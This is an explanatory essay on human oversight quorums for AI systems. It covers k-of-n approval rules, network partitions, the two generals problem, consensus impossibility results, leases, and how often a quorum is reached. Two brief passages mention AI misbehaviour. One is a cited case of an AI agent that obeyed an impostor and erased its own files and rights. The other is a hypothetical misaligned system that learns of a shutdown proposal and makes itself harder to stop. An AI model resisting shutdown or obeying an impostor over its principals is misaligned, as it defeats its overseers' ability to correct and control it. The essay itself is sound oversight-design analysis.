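# How human oversight quorums fail when overseers are separated or cut off

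## What an oversight quorum is and how its members get cut off

For some decisions, organisations require several people to agree before anyone acts. Missile crews work under such rules, and so do the holders of certain cryptographic keys. A company may adopt a similar rule for releasing an AI model or shutting it down. An oversight quorum is the smallest set of people whose agreement the rule requires. Sometimes these people cannot reach one another in time, and the rule fails.

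Suppose a company runs an AI service and gives five people, Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara and Emil, joint authority over it. The company may release a new model only if at least three of them agree. Ana, Ben and Chen work at one site, and Dara and Emil work at another. A network fault then cuts communication between the sites but not within them. Ana, Ben and Chen can still release a model, because there are three of them. Dara and Emil cannot, and they have no way to learn whether the others have done so. If the fault had also isolated Chen, no three of them could have communicated, so nobody could have released a model even though all five were still available.

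In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity by one or more people, often across several organisations, who monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They add that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. A quorum rule deliberately divides that control among its members, so a network fault can leave someone who understands the problem without the control to fix it. Dara, for example, may be the only one who sees that the service is doing harm, but she cannot act on it alone.

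### What the rule guards against

The company's arrangement is a k-of-n rule, under which any k of n named people suffice. Here k is three and n is five. A two-person rule is 2-of-2 if it names both people, and 2-of-n if any two people from a qualified group suffice.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction to units that handle nuclear weapons, uses a two-person concept to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". This covers both error and malice. A second person who doesn't understand the task can't act as a check, so the instruction requires each team member to know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team.

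Under the same instruction, team members may briefly lose sight of each other where constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible. A violation occurs when a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if that person does nothing. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* likewise prohibits any lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset.

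Equipment can enforce the quorum that regulations require. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, cites the Titan II missile, whose crew had to turn two keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to turn both. Cryptographers do something similar with threshold schemes, which split a secret key into shares so that a set number of holders must take part before the key works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends these schemes because they spread the trust that would otherwise rest on single operators (NIST, 2019) and help prevent single points of failure in the technology.

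A quorum also gives some protection against coercion and haste. A blackmailer who controls Emil still needs two more of the three consents required for a release. Collecting three consents takes time, and somebody has to explain the proposal to people who did not write it. These protections are weaker if the members fail together. For example, three people who read the same mistaken test report can all approve a dangerous model in good faith.

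### Failure to act and wrongful action

Such a rule can fail in two ways. A failure to act occurs when action is needed but the quorum cannot assemble in time. A wrongful action is one that people should not take, or that they take without the agreement the rule was meant to secure.

Lowering k usually makes approval easier to get but also easier to abuse, and raising it does the reverse. If the company lowers k from three to two, Dara and Emil can release an urgent repair to the model from their side of the broken network, but any two careless or corrupt members can also release a bad one. If it raises k to five, a thief needs every member's consent, but one member with a flat phone battery can hold up everything. NIST typically presents threshold cryptography in similar terms, as a trade-off between security properties such as the secrecy and availability of a key.

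In a group of five, requiring three members also prevents the two sides of a broken network from both holding a quorum, because any two sets of three share a member and nobody can be on both sides. If k were two, both sides could hold a quorum, and Ana's side might release the model while Dara's side withdrew it, each within the rules. Engineers call this split-brain, where two separated parts of one group each believe they hold authority and act on it.

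The trade-off holds only while other things stay equal. A second telephone line between the sites makes failure to act less likely without changing the number of required consents. But adding two members while k stays at three affects both sides of the trade-off, because it gives the company more people to call on and a wrongdoer more people to try to deceive.

Honest disagreement is enough to produce both failures at the extremes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group whose members all want the common good and each estimate an initiative's value with a random error. If any one member may go ahead, the most optimistic estimate decides. When five people consider an initiative whose true value is one standard deviation of their errors below zero, each has about a one in six chance of wrongly favouring it,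 but the chance that at least one goes ahead is more than half. If any one member may block, the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group passes up good initiatives for the same reason. Their examples include a committee that is quorate only when every member attends. The model assumes independent errors, but people who share a briefing will tend to make the same errors, which makes the size of the group matter less.

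### Starting something and stopping it

A high quorum is a cautious rule for starting something, such as releasing a new model. If the five members cannot agree, the old model stays in place and the company loses time. The same rule can be reckless for shutting down a harmful service, because the harm continues while the members try to reach one another. If the three-of-five rule also applied to shutdown, Dara and Emil could not stop the service until the network recovered.

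In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest that shutting down some powerful AI systems should perhaps require the full consensus of the overseeing stakeholders, while for others any one stakeholder could have the authority to order a shutdown alone. They do not say which systems should follow which rule. In the five-person company, the two rules are 5-of-5 and 1-of-5. Under 5-of-5, the service keeps running while the link is broken, even if all five people want to stop it. Dara could stop it under 1-of-5 without reaching any of her colleagues, but only if her order can still reach the machines, since a fault can cut people off from the system they oversee as well as from each other.

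Critch and Krueger also see dangers in letting anyone stop the system. Stakeholders who often doubt that it is working properly may halt it so frequently that it becomes useless. If a society has come to depend on the system, a malicious actor who gains access to the shutdown mechanism can use the threat of a shutdown against it. Critch and Krueger would give the power to stop the system only to secure and trustworthy institutions and make that power revocable. They also see this problem as a reason not to build systems whose sudden loss would cause widespread harm.

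Their simplest example of shared control is a program that will not run until several users have entered passwords. Such a lock can also serve as a stop rule if the service may keep running only while k of its n overseers renew their consent. Any n − k + 1 of them can then halt it by withholding consent. With five overseers, one refusal halts the service if all five must consent, and three refusals halt it if only three must. An unreachable overseer has the same effect as one who refuses.

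Ordinary machinery mostly follows the 1-of-n pattern. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law allocates the power to halt machines, quotes the international standard for emergency stops, which requires that "a single human action" be enough. But people can still fail to act when no quorum is needed. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened round his throat. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because it worried that a prankster's sudden stop could throw riders off their feet. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

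The case for letting anyone stop a process is weaker when stopping is itself dangerous. Perez explains that abruptly halting a chemical plant can set off the runaway reaction or toxic release that the halt was supposed to prevent. California's refinery rule, which followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, therefore allows any employee to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. An employee who sees the danger may then have to communicate it to the operator, and that communication can fail.

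### How members lose contact

Ana sends Dara an urgent request for a decision and hears nothing. Several different things may have happened:

- The channel is dead. Ana's line to Dara carries nothing, though another route might work.
- The message or the answer is late. Dara has agreed, and her agreement will arrive after the moment for it has passed.
- The link works in one direction only. Dara reads every message from Ana, and none of her replies get through.
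- A partition has split the group into parts that work internally and cannot reach each other. It has taken Dara and Emil away together, so a company that counted on five independent people has lost two to one fault, a common-cause failure. A partition can also be partial: Ana and Dara cannot reach each other, while Chen can reach both.
- Dara is absent or incapacitated. She may be on an aircraft, in hospital or dead, and every channel to her works perfectly.

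In a sixth case, Ana gets an answer but cannot confirm that it came from Dara. She risks a wrongful action if she accepts it, and rejecting it leaves her where she would be if Dara had not replied. Perez describes an AI agent that took orders from an impostor. Copying the owner's display name was enough to get the agent to erase its files, give up its administrator rights and shut down.

Critch and Krueger add a reason that an overseer may stay silent even when the communication line works. A committee member who suspects that the AI system is misaligned may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system could learn of the proposal, survive the vote and make itself harder to stop.

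To Ana, everything on the list looks the same. Computers have this difficulty too. Hazelcast's *Network Partitioning*, the documentation for a system that runs on a cluster of machines, warns that a process that pauses for long enough can look like one that has crashed. The rest of the cluster then carries on without it, and the parts begin to operate independently. The paused machine may not detect anything wrong. The usual remedy is a time limit, after which the others treat a silent member as gone. A short limit excludes members who are only slow, while a long one keeps the others waiting for members who will never return. Sending confirmations doesn't solve the problem, because no number of them can make both ends certain when the link may lose messages. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) covers 136 failures that partitions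 caused in 25 distributed systems, most of which had catastrophic effects such as lost data.

People also make the mistake of reading motives into silence. In *The Mutual Knowledge Problem*, Cramton (2001) followed 13 student teams whose members worked from different universities, and compared what they wrote about one another with their e-mails and online chats. Members fell silent because of a mistyped address, a spring holiday or a walk to the computer laboratory, but their partners often took the silence for unwillingness.

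Two teammates, Paul and Don, had a one-way link without knowing it. Paul's mailing list left out Don and included a student from another team, who never mentioned the mistake. Paul received Don's messages, but Don received none of the six that Paul believed he had sent to the whole team. When Don proposed a different online meeting place from the one Paul had found, Paul attributed this to resentment. Even after he discovered the mailing list error, Paul described the episode as a power struggle. In another team, a member who had received an e-mail from the Canadian partners said nothing when others complained that the Canadians had not written.

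Cramton reviewed all 13 cases to judge how common and how serious each kind of problem was, but 13 student teams are a small sample for estimating how often such misreadings happen elsewhere. Students on a course project also have less reason than trained key-holders to check whether a message got through when no one replies. But people acting in good faith can make the same mistake in a quorum after an ordinary communication fault. Ana might take Dara's silence for a refusal, or for consent, when Dara has never seen the question.

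### What happens when no answer comes

A guarded process's default on silence is whether it continues, stops, or passes to someone else when no valid decision arrives. Every guarded process has a default, even if nobody chose it. In the five-person company, an unreleased model stays unreleased and a running service keeps running.

Process plants often reverse the second of these. Perez notes that in a common design, a loss of power or signal drives the plant towards a safe state, so a cut wire acts as a stop order. This protects the plant when an operator has died or a cable has burnt and no order can arrive. However, a trivial fault can also halt production, and the design works only if there is a safe state to enter, which an AI service that hospitals rely on may not have.

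People who have lost contact can respond in three broad ways. The first is to wait, which keeps the required agreement intact but risks failing to act. Waiting often does little harm when the decision is whether to release a new model.

A fallback rule can reduce or move the required agreement when members are out of reach. The Air Force instruction, for example, lets people depart from the two-person concept when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon, though it doesn't count war-plan exercises as emergencies. Fallback rules become dangerous if both sides of a partition can invoke them. If the company lets two members decide whenever the others have been silent for an hour, both sites can act on their own after an hour apart, and the three-of-five rule no longer protects against split-brain. The fallback rule also gives two dishonest members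 a reason to cut the cable, since they could then decide without the others.

Overseers can also make an advance delegation, which gives a subordinate authority to use only after losing contact with the superior. The five might agree that the night operator at Dara's site may shut the service down if fifteen minutes of calling fails to reach a quorum. The operator then needs no message from anyone while contact is down, but must judge correctly that contact is lost, with no better evidence than Ana had. Fifteen minutes of silence may mean that nobody at the other site knows about the emergency, or that Ana, Ben and Chen saw the same alarm, decided to keep the service running because a hospital depends on it, and sent a reply that never arrived.

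## What can be proved about agreement over unreliable links

The proof that confirmations can't settle Ana's and Dara's doubts is short. Its assumptions matter because some related results hold only for machines.

### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may never arrive. They have no plan in advance, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit the problem to Jim Gray, who introduced it in 1978.

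Suppose General A proposes an attack at dawn and the message arrives. A does not know that it has arrived, so B sends a receipt. Now B doesn't know whether the receipt arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to confirm the receipt, which leaves A in doubt again. Some cleverer procedure might still exist, but the following argument rules out all of them:

1. Suppose a procedure guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that it sometimes leads to an attack. Of all the nights that end in an attack, pick one with the fewest delivered messages.
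2. At least one message arrived that night, because without any message neither general attacks.
3. Replay the night with one change. The enemy captures the messenger who made the last delivery, and any messenger who sets out later.
4. The general who sent that last message sees exactly what he saw before, so he attacks.
5. The procedure guarantees a joint attack, so the other general must attack too, without having received the message.
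6. The generals have now attacked with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice made in the first step.

Under any procedure that prevents one general from attacking alone, therefore, neither general ever attacks, even when every messenger gets through, because each must allow for messages that might have failed. Allowing the generals to attack at different times doesn't help. Halpern and Moses prove that no procedure can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too.

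The generals can, however, make a joint attack very likely. A could send five messengers and attack regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger independently has a one in ten chance of capture, the chance that A attacks alone is one in 100,000. If all five have to cross the same bridge, one patrol can stop them all, and this common-cause failure could raise the risk back to about one in ten.

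The proof concerns actions that two parties must take together or not at all. Many quorum rules avoid the difficulty because the action happens in one place. If Ana controls the release and needs three consents, Dara can send hers and do nothing more. If her consent is lost, the company may fail to act, but nobody releases a model without a quorum. The difficulty returns if both sites have to switch models together, for example because running two different models would corrupt their shared customer records.

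### Why confirmations never produce common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show that generals who follow a correct procedure can attack only when the attack is common knowledge between them. They also show that when messages may get lost, no fact becomes common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", but common knowledge requires infinitely many.

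Other tasks need only a few levels. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Each child then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes at once, so both answer yes the second time. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked this out, because neither would have known that the other knew at least one of them was muddy.

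If an engineer telephones two overseers, Ana and Dara, separately about an alarm, both know about it, but Ana doesn't know that Dara knows. She would know this if the engineer had told them both on a group call.

Uncertain delay can prevent common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose a message from Ana reaches Dara either immediately or after exactly one minute, and does not include its sending time. Ana sends it at noon, so by 12:01 she knows that Dara has it. But if it took the full minute, Dara can't rule out that Ana sent it at 12:01 and it arrived instantly, so she can't be sure until 12:02 that Ana knows she has it. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes another minute, so they never reach common knowledge. If the message includes its sending time and both use the same clock, they have common knowledge at 12:01.

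Because timing in real systems is always somewhat uncertain, Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither machines nor people can acquire common knowledge of a new fact. They square this with ordinary experience by noting that few tasks require perfect simultaneity. It is often enough for everyone to learn something within a few seconds of each other, or by a stated time on their own clocks. An announcement that a model goes live at 15:00 can work on a link with a known maximum delay, but not reliably on one that may lose the announcement.

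The generals can avoid the problem by agreeing on a plan before they separate, because the proof assumes that they begin without one. If they share a clock, the arrival of five o'clock becomes common knowledge without any message, so they can carry out a prearranged attack at that hour. They cannot guarantee a joint cancellation, however, because calling off the attack is the same problem with the actions reversed.

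### The electronic mail game

The two generals refuse to accept any risk. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that players who weigh gains against losses may also be unable to coordinate, even after many messages.

In a version with Ana and Dara, each must choose whether to act or hold, and only Ana learns whether there is an emergency. Emergencies have a probability below one half. The payoffs are:

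| | Both act | Both hold | One acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 10 each | 0 each | −20 for the one who acts, 0 for the other |
| No emergency | 0 each | 10 each | −20 for the one who acts, 0 for the other |

The numbers are illustrative, but the loss from acting alone must exceed the gain from acting together. In an emergency, Ana's computer automatically sends a message to Dara's, Dara's automatically replies, Ana's confirms the reply, and so on. Each message has a one in a hundred chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

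Suppose Ana holds when there is no emergency. If Dara's computer has sent nothing, either there is no emergency or the first message got lost. It is much more likely that there is no emergency, so Dara holds.

Suppose there is an emergency, and Ana's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Given that no reply came, the chance that Dara received nothing is about 50.25%, and in that case Dara holds. Even if Dara would act on receiving the message, acting is worth at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20 to Ana, or about −5. Holding is worth 0, so Ana holds.

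Dara is in the same position after sending one reply. If she hears nothing back, her reply is slightly more likely to have been lost than Ana's next message, so Ana is probably holding, and Dara holds too. The same argument applies after every later message. Even after a hundred messages, when each knows that the other knows of the emergency, and so on through many levels, neither acts. *Faulty Communication*, an article on variations of the game, extends the result to more realistic message timing and to larger groups that meet publicly but never all together.

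The result depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for acting alone were 5 instead of 20, Ana would gain about 2.5 on average by acting after her first message, provided Dara acts when it arrives. The chain of reasoning would then stop at its second step. An action that does little harm when one person takes it alone is therefore much easier to coordinate than one that does great harm.

Unlimited confirmations also contribute to the problem. If the system sent one message and no replies, Ana would know that Dara had a 99% chance of receiving it. If Dara acts on receipt, which Dara would have good reason to do, acting would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 to Ana. They could still both hold out of mistrust, but holding would no longer be the only rational choice. A rule that sets a fixed number of confirmations may therefore work better than one that keeps requiring more.

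### Agreement when nobody can tell slow from dead

A perfectly reliable link would not solve every problem. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved a result about groups whose messages always arrive. Their subject was computer processes, but the five overseers can take the place of the processes if they follow these assumptions:

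- Each member starts with one of two values, such as "release" or "hold". Members who decide must all choose the same value, decisions are final, and both outcomes must be possible.
- Every message arrives intact and exactly once, but there is no limit on how long it takes or how slowly a member works.
- Members have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect that someone has stopped.
- At most one member may stop, without warning. Nobody lies.
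- Everyone follows a deterministic procedure, which leaves nothing to chance.

No procedure can then guarantee that the group reaches a decision. The theorem holds even if only one member is required to decide.

The first part of the proof shows that the members' starting opinions do not always determine the outcome. Suppose they did. Some sets of opinions would then always lead to release and others always to hold. Changing one person's opinion at a time can turn a set of the first kind into one of the second, so at some step two sets with different outcomes differ only in, say, Chen's opinion. But Chen may have stopped before telling anyone what she thinks. The other four would then have the same information in both cases and would reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. So for at least one set of starting opinions, the outcome depends on the order of events.

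The second part shows that unlucky timing can keep the outcome open. Suppose both outcomes are possible and a message is waiting for Ben. Suppose also, for contradiction, that the outcome is always settled once he receives it, whatever happens first. Then there must be two histories that differ by one event just before Ben's message, with release following in one and hold in the other. If the extra event involves somebody else, swapping it with Ben's message changes nothing, so the outcomes cannot differ. If it involves Ben, he could go silent at that point. The others must then decide without him, because he may have stopped, and they can't tell which history they are in. If Ben was only slow, his return would make their decision wrong in one of the two histories.

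So the message can always reach Ben, perhaps after some other events, with both outcomes still possible. Repeating this for each member in turn produces an endless sequence in which every message arrives but the group never decides. This can happen even when nobody has stopped, as long as the members have to allow for the possibility that somebody has.

This is a failure to act rather than a wrongful action, because no two members decide differently. It also depends on the possibility that a member stops partway through. Fischer and colleagues give a procedure that always reaches a decision if a majority of members are working at the start and none stops later, even if no member knows beforehand who is missing.

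### Time limits and chance

Ana has a clock and can stop waiting after an hour. If she knows the longest that a message can take and the longest that a colleague can take, silence beyond those limits proves that something has failed. She needs both limits. *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, by Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, shows that one crash can prevent agreement if either message delays or relative working speeds have no fixed bound.

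Real networks seldom have a limit on message delay that always holds. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) analysed two intermediate cases. In one, a limit exists but is unknown. In the other, the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment, such as when engineers finish repairing the network. The paper's procedures never allow two working members to decide differently, however badly the network behaves. They guarantee a decision only after delays have stayed within the limit for long enough. The DISC conference (2007) awarded the paper the Dijkstra Prize and credited it with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

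These procedures do not treat a late message as proof that its sender has failed. Dwork and colleagues warn that if the time limit is too short, all the members could soon count as faulty, and a faulty member's decision doesn't have to match anyone else's. It is safer to use a timeout to prompt another attempt at reaching a quorum. If Ana's call to Dara times out, she can try Emil, but she still needs three consents.

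Randomness provides another way around the theorem. Fischer and colleagues suggest requiring only that a procedure reach a decision with probability 1. In a simplified version, five deadlocked members each toss a coin to choose their next vote. All five coins match one time in sixteen, so the chance that the deadlock lasts 50 rounds is about 4%, and it shrinks with each further round, though no round is certain to be the last. This works because a pattern of delays fixed in advance can't depend on how the coins land, but it doesn't help two generals who need an absolute guarantee over a link that loses messages.

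### Consistency or availability

During a partition, people on each side may still need answers. Suppose both sites keep a record of which AI model the company has approved. Ana's site withdraws approval while the link is down. A minute later, an operator at Dara's site asks whether the model is still approved. Dara's site can answer from its old record, which is now wrong, or wait until the link returns to answer.

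In 2002 Gilbert and Lynch proved, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, that no system can guarantee both consistency and availability if the network may lose any number of messages. They define consistency as behaving like a single machine that handles requests one at a time, so that a reader always sees the latest completed change. Availability means that every working machine eventually answers every request it receives.

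The proof works like the example. Suppose the machines are split into two groups and every message between them is lost. Availability requires one group to accept a change and the other to answer a question that arrives afterward. The second group has received only what it would have received if there had been no change, so its answer is out of date.

Clocks make the conflict easier to manage but don't remove it. When delays are known, a machine can conclude that a message has been lost and give a possibly outdated answer only in that case. Gilbert and Lynch describe a system in which a central machine numbers every change and keeps resending it until all the other machines have confirmed it. Once the network has lost no messages for a set time, later answers reflect every change that finished before that period began.

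Quorum rules usually give up availability. Under Gilbert and Lynch's definition, the five-person company's system is unavailable as soon as Dara's side has to refuse a request, even though most of the group is working normally. The company may accept a refusal when the request is for a release, but for an urgent shutdown it may prefer that Dara's side act on possibly outdated information.

### Why quorums must overlap

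Any two groups of k people drawn from the same n share at least 2k − n members. With a quorum of three out of five, the overlap is at least one person, which is enough to rule out rival quorums.

The overlap works only if the shared person remembers the first decision and refuses to support a conflicting one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen approve a release. If Chen then joins Dara and Emil at Dara's site, the three of them have enough votes to cancel it. Chen has to tell Dara and Emil about the release, so that they knowingly replace the earlier decision instead of issuing a rival one.

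The same counting shows how large a group must be. If t of its n members may stop, the remaining n − t must be enough for a quorum, and any two quorums of that size must share at least one person. This requires n to be at least 2t + 1, so five people can tolerate the loss of two. If t members may lie, any two quorums must share at least t + 1 people, so that at least one of them is honest. Then n must be at least 3t + 1, so five people can tolerate only one liar, with a quorum of four. Dwork and colleagues prove that these minimums cannot be lowered when message delays are bounded only some of the time.

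Conflicting actions may have different quorums. If a release needs three of the five people and a shutdown needs one, the two groups need not overlap, because 3 + 1 is less than 5. Dara could order a shutdown while Ana's side orders a release. To guarantee an overlap while still letting one person order a shutdown, the company would have to require all five for a release. Alternatively, it could accept that the orders may conflict and have the machines always obey the shutdown order.

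Split-brain can also arise from a rule that seems to require a majority. Suppose the company doesn't want to wait for unreachable members, so it lets a majority of those still in contact decide. When the link breaks, Ana's side has three people, so Ana and Ben can decide. Dara's side has two, so Dara and Emil can decide. Each pair follows the rule, but the pairs have no member in common. If the fault also isolates Chen, the rule lets her decide alone.

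A safer rule requires three of the original five to agree before the group gets smaller. Ana, Ben and Chen can then vote to remove Dara and Emil, and afterwards let any two of the three decide. Dara and Emil cannot remove the others because they have only two votes. If one of the three later joins them, that person knows about the removal and can refuse to vote under the old rule.

### Authority that expires

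A lease grants authority for a limited time, so the authority ends even if the holder is out of contact and can't receive a message withdrawing it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server lets nobody else change the file without that computer's permission. If the computer doesn't respond, the server waits until the lease runs out before allowing the change.

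The company could use leases to make sure that only one site runs its AI service. Suppose Ana's site grants Dara's site permission to run it until 12:10, and at 12:05 sends a renewal until 12:15. The link then breaks, and Ana doesn't know whether the renewal arrived. Dara's site will stop at 12:15 if it did and at 12:10 if it didn't, so Ana waits until 12:16, allowing a minute for differences between the clocks, and then starts the service at her own site. The two sites never run the service at the same time, even though neither has heard from the other since the link broke.

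Leases can leave the service with nobody running it for up to several minutes. Gray and Cheriton write that failures "affect performance, not correctness", provided that machines don't misbehave in arbitrary ways. Shorter leases reduce the wait but require more frequent renewals and make a brief network fault more likely to interrupt the service. For file copies, *Leases* found terms of around ten seconds efficient. Human overseers would need much longer terms because they can't approve a renewal every ten seconds.

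Leases also depend on clocks that keep nearly the same time. If the clock at Dara's site runs five minutes slow, both sites may run the service at the same time. The same can happen if a computer pauses, resumes after its lease has expired, and finishes an earlier task without checking the time.

### Which results apply to people

The two generals proof applies to people as well as machines, because it requires only that each general act on what has reached him and that the procedure never allow a lone attack. People may act differently on the same evidence from one night to the next, which makes a guarantee harder to give. However, they also have sources of information other than messages. Ana and Dara might both see smoke from the same building, and this shared observation would serve as a second channel between them.

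People can also decide that a small risk is acceptable. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that attacking after a few messages can be sensible. He imagines generals who exchange seventeen messages, stay in camp, and then have to explain to their queen why they didn't attack. In many experiments on close variants of the problem, a large number of people act after a limited exchange of messages.

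Lederman blames the gap between theory and behaviour on an assumption about rationality. In the standard argument, each general attacks only if he believes that the other will, and this rule is common belief, meaning that both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on. Lederman proves that if this series of beliefs stops at any finite depth, the generals may attack without a common belief that they will. A general who has received several messages may think that any sensible colleague would attack by now. The same change allows players to act in the electronic mail game, so the prediction that they never will is a poor guide to what people do.

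This makes joint action possible but not safe. Ana may think two confirmations are enough while Dara waits for four. If they have exchanged three, Ana acts alone. Agreeing on the number beforehand prevents this misunderstanding, though the last message may still get lost.

The theorem of Fischer and colleagues applies less directly to human groups. Overseers have clocks, can set deadlines and don't follow a fixed program, so an endless run of unlucky delays is not a realistic worry. Their main difficulty is that they can't tell a slow colleague from a dead one, and the proof relies on the same difficulty.

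Gilbert and Lynch's result applies to people who need an up-to-date answer from someone they can't reach. Dara may guess correctly that Ana has withdrawn the model, because she knows how Ana thinks or has seen the same alarm. A computer could make a similar guess, but neither guess is guaranteed to be right. People can also badly misread silence, as when Cramton's students mistook communication faults for unwillingness.

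The arithmetic of overlapping quorums is the same for people as for computers, but a computer can record its vote and automatically reject a conflicting request. A tired overseer may forget having consented to an earlier request, or believe that a new emergency cancels that consent. Leases have a similar weakness if they rely on someone noticing that time has run out. An operator convinced that the service must stay up may keep it running after permission expires, while Ana, who has waited as the rule requires, starts a second copy.

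## Calculating when a quorum can be reached and when it errs

A company can't guarantee that its overseers will reach agreement, but it can estimate how often a quorum rule will fail. It needs to know how often each overseer answers a call and how often each makes a mistake. The figures below for Ana and her colleagues are illustrative, and a real company would have to measure its own.

### Reaching enough people

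Suppose each of n people answers an urgent call with probability q, and whether one answers has no bearing on whether another does. The chance that exactly i of them answer is C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. A k-of-n rule works if k or more answer, so its chance of success is the sum of these terms:

P(at least k answer) = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

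With q = 0.9 and a 2-of-3 rule, the chance that exactly two overseers answer is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, and the chance that all three do is 0.9³ = 0.729. The chance of reaching a quorum is the sum of these, 0.972.

The same formula gives the chance of wrongful approval. Suppose a proposal would release a dangerous model and each overseer has a 0.05 chance of mistakenly approving it. If all n overseers vote and their mistakes are independent, replacing q with 0.05 gives the chance that at least k of them approve it.

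| Rule | Chance of reaching a quorum | Chance of wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1-of-2 | 0.99 | 0.0975 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.81 | 0.0025 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.972 | 0.00725 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.991 | 0.00116 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.590 | 0.0000003 |

Going from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 cuts the chance of missing a quorum from 19% to under 3%. It also nearly triples the chance of wrongful approval, because three different pairs could now make the mistake. The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-2 on both measures, but it requires the company to keep three more people on call, and its advantage depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

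An overseer who answers may still refuse a proposal that deserves approval. If that happens 5% of the time, each overseer answers and approves with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The chance of approval then falls to 0.976 under 3-of-5 and 0.731 under 2-of-2.

The value of q also depends on the deadline. Dara may be almost certain to answer within a day but unlikely to within ten minutes at three in the morning. A rule that works well for planned releases can therefore work badly in an emergency, even with the same people and telephones.

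### Majority rule or a single decider

If each person has only a 0.4 chance of answering in time, the 3-of-5 rule succeeds with probability 0.317. A 2-of-3 rule does slightly better, at 0.352, and a single decider does better still, at 0.4.

The same reversal occurs in all systems whose quorums must overlap. Suppose each person is independently reachable with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, majority rule is at least as available as any other overlapping system. If it is below one half, giving one person all the authority is at least as available as any alternative. In *Optimal availability quorum systems*, Amir and Wool (1998) attribute the first half of this result to Barbara and Garcia-Molina's *The Reliability of Voting Mechanisms* (1987) and the second half to later work, including a 1995 article by Peleg and Wool. Peleg and Wool called the two arrangements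 "democracy" and "monarchy".

*Quorum Availability* (Brooker, 2021) includes a simple explanation from a correspondent, JP Longmore. Suppose a group of three that needs two answers gains two members and now needs three. The newcomers change the outcome in only two cases. If exactly one of the original three answers, the newcomers create a quorum when they both answer. If exactly two of the original three answer, the newcomers prevent a quorum when they both stay silent, because two answers are no longer enough. When each person answers with probability q = 0.9, the first case has a probability of 0.022 and the second 0.002, so the larger group does better. At q = 0.4, the probabilities are 0.069 and 0.104, so it does worse. The first case is always q/(1 − q) times as likely as the second, so the larger group does better only when q is above one half.

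This result concerns only availability, and it applies only to rules whose quorums must overlap. The single decider approves a dangerous model one time in twenty, compared with about one time in 860 for the group of five. Under a 1-of-5 rule, where quorums need not overlap, the chance that somebody answers is 0.922 even at q = 0.4. This rule suits an emergency stop because two people giving the same order do no harm.

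Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, finds the result counterintuitive and doubts that it matters much in practice. Machines may fail independently when few fail, but when most fail at once there is probably a shared cause, such as a power cut or a technician's mistake. The same probably goes for people. If most of the overseers miss calls at night, they may all live in the same time zone, and recruiting someone on another continent would do more good than letting one overseer decide.

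### Giving some people more votes

A quorum rule can give more votes to people who are easier to reach. Gifford (1979), in *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data*, proposed such a scheme for computer files kept in several copies. Each copy carries some number of votes. A user must collect r votes to read the file and w votes to change it, and r + w must exceed the total number of votes, so every reader consults at least one copy with the latest change.

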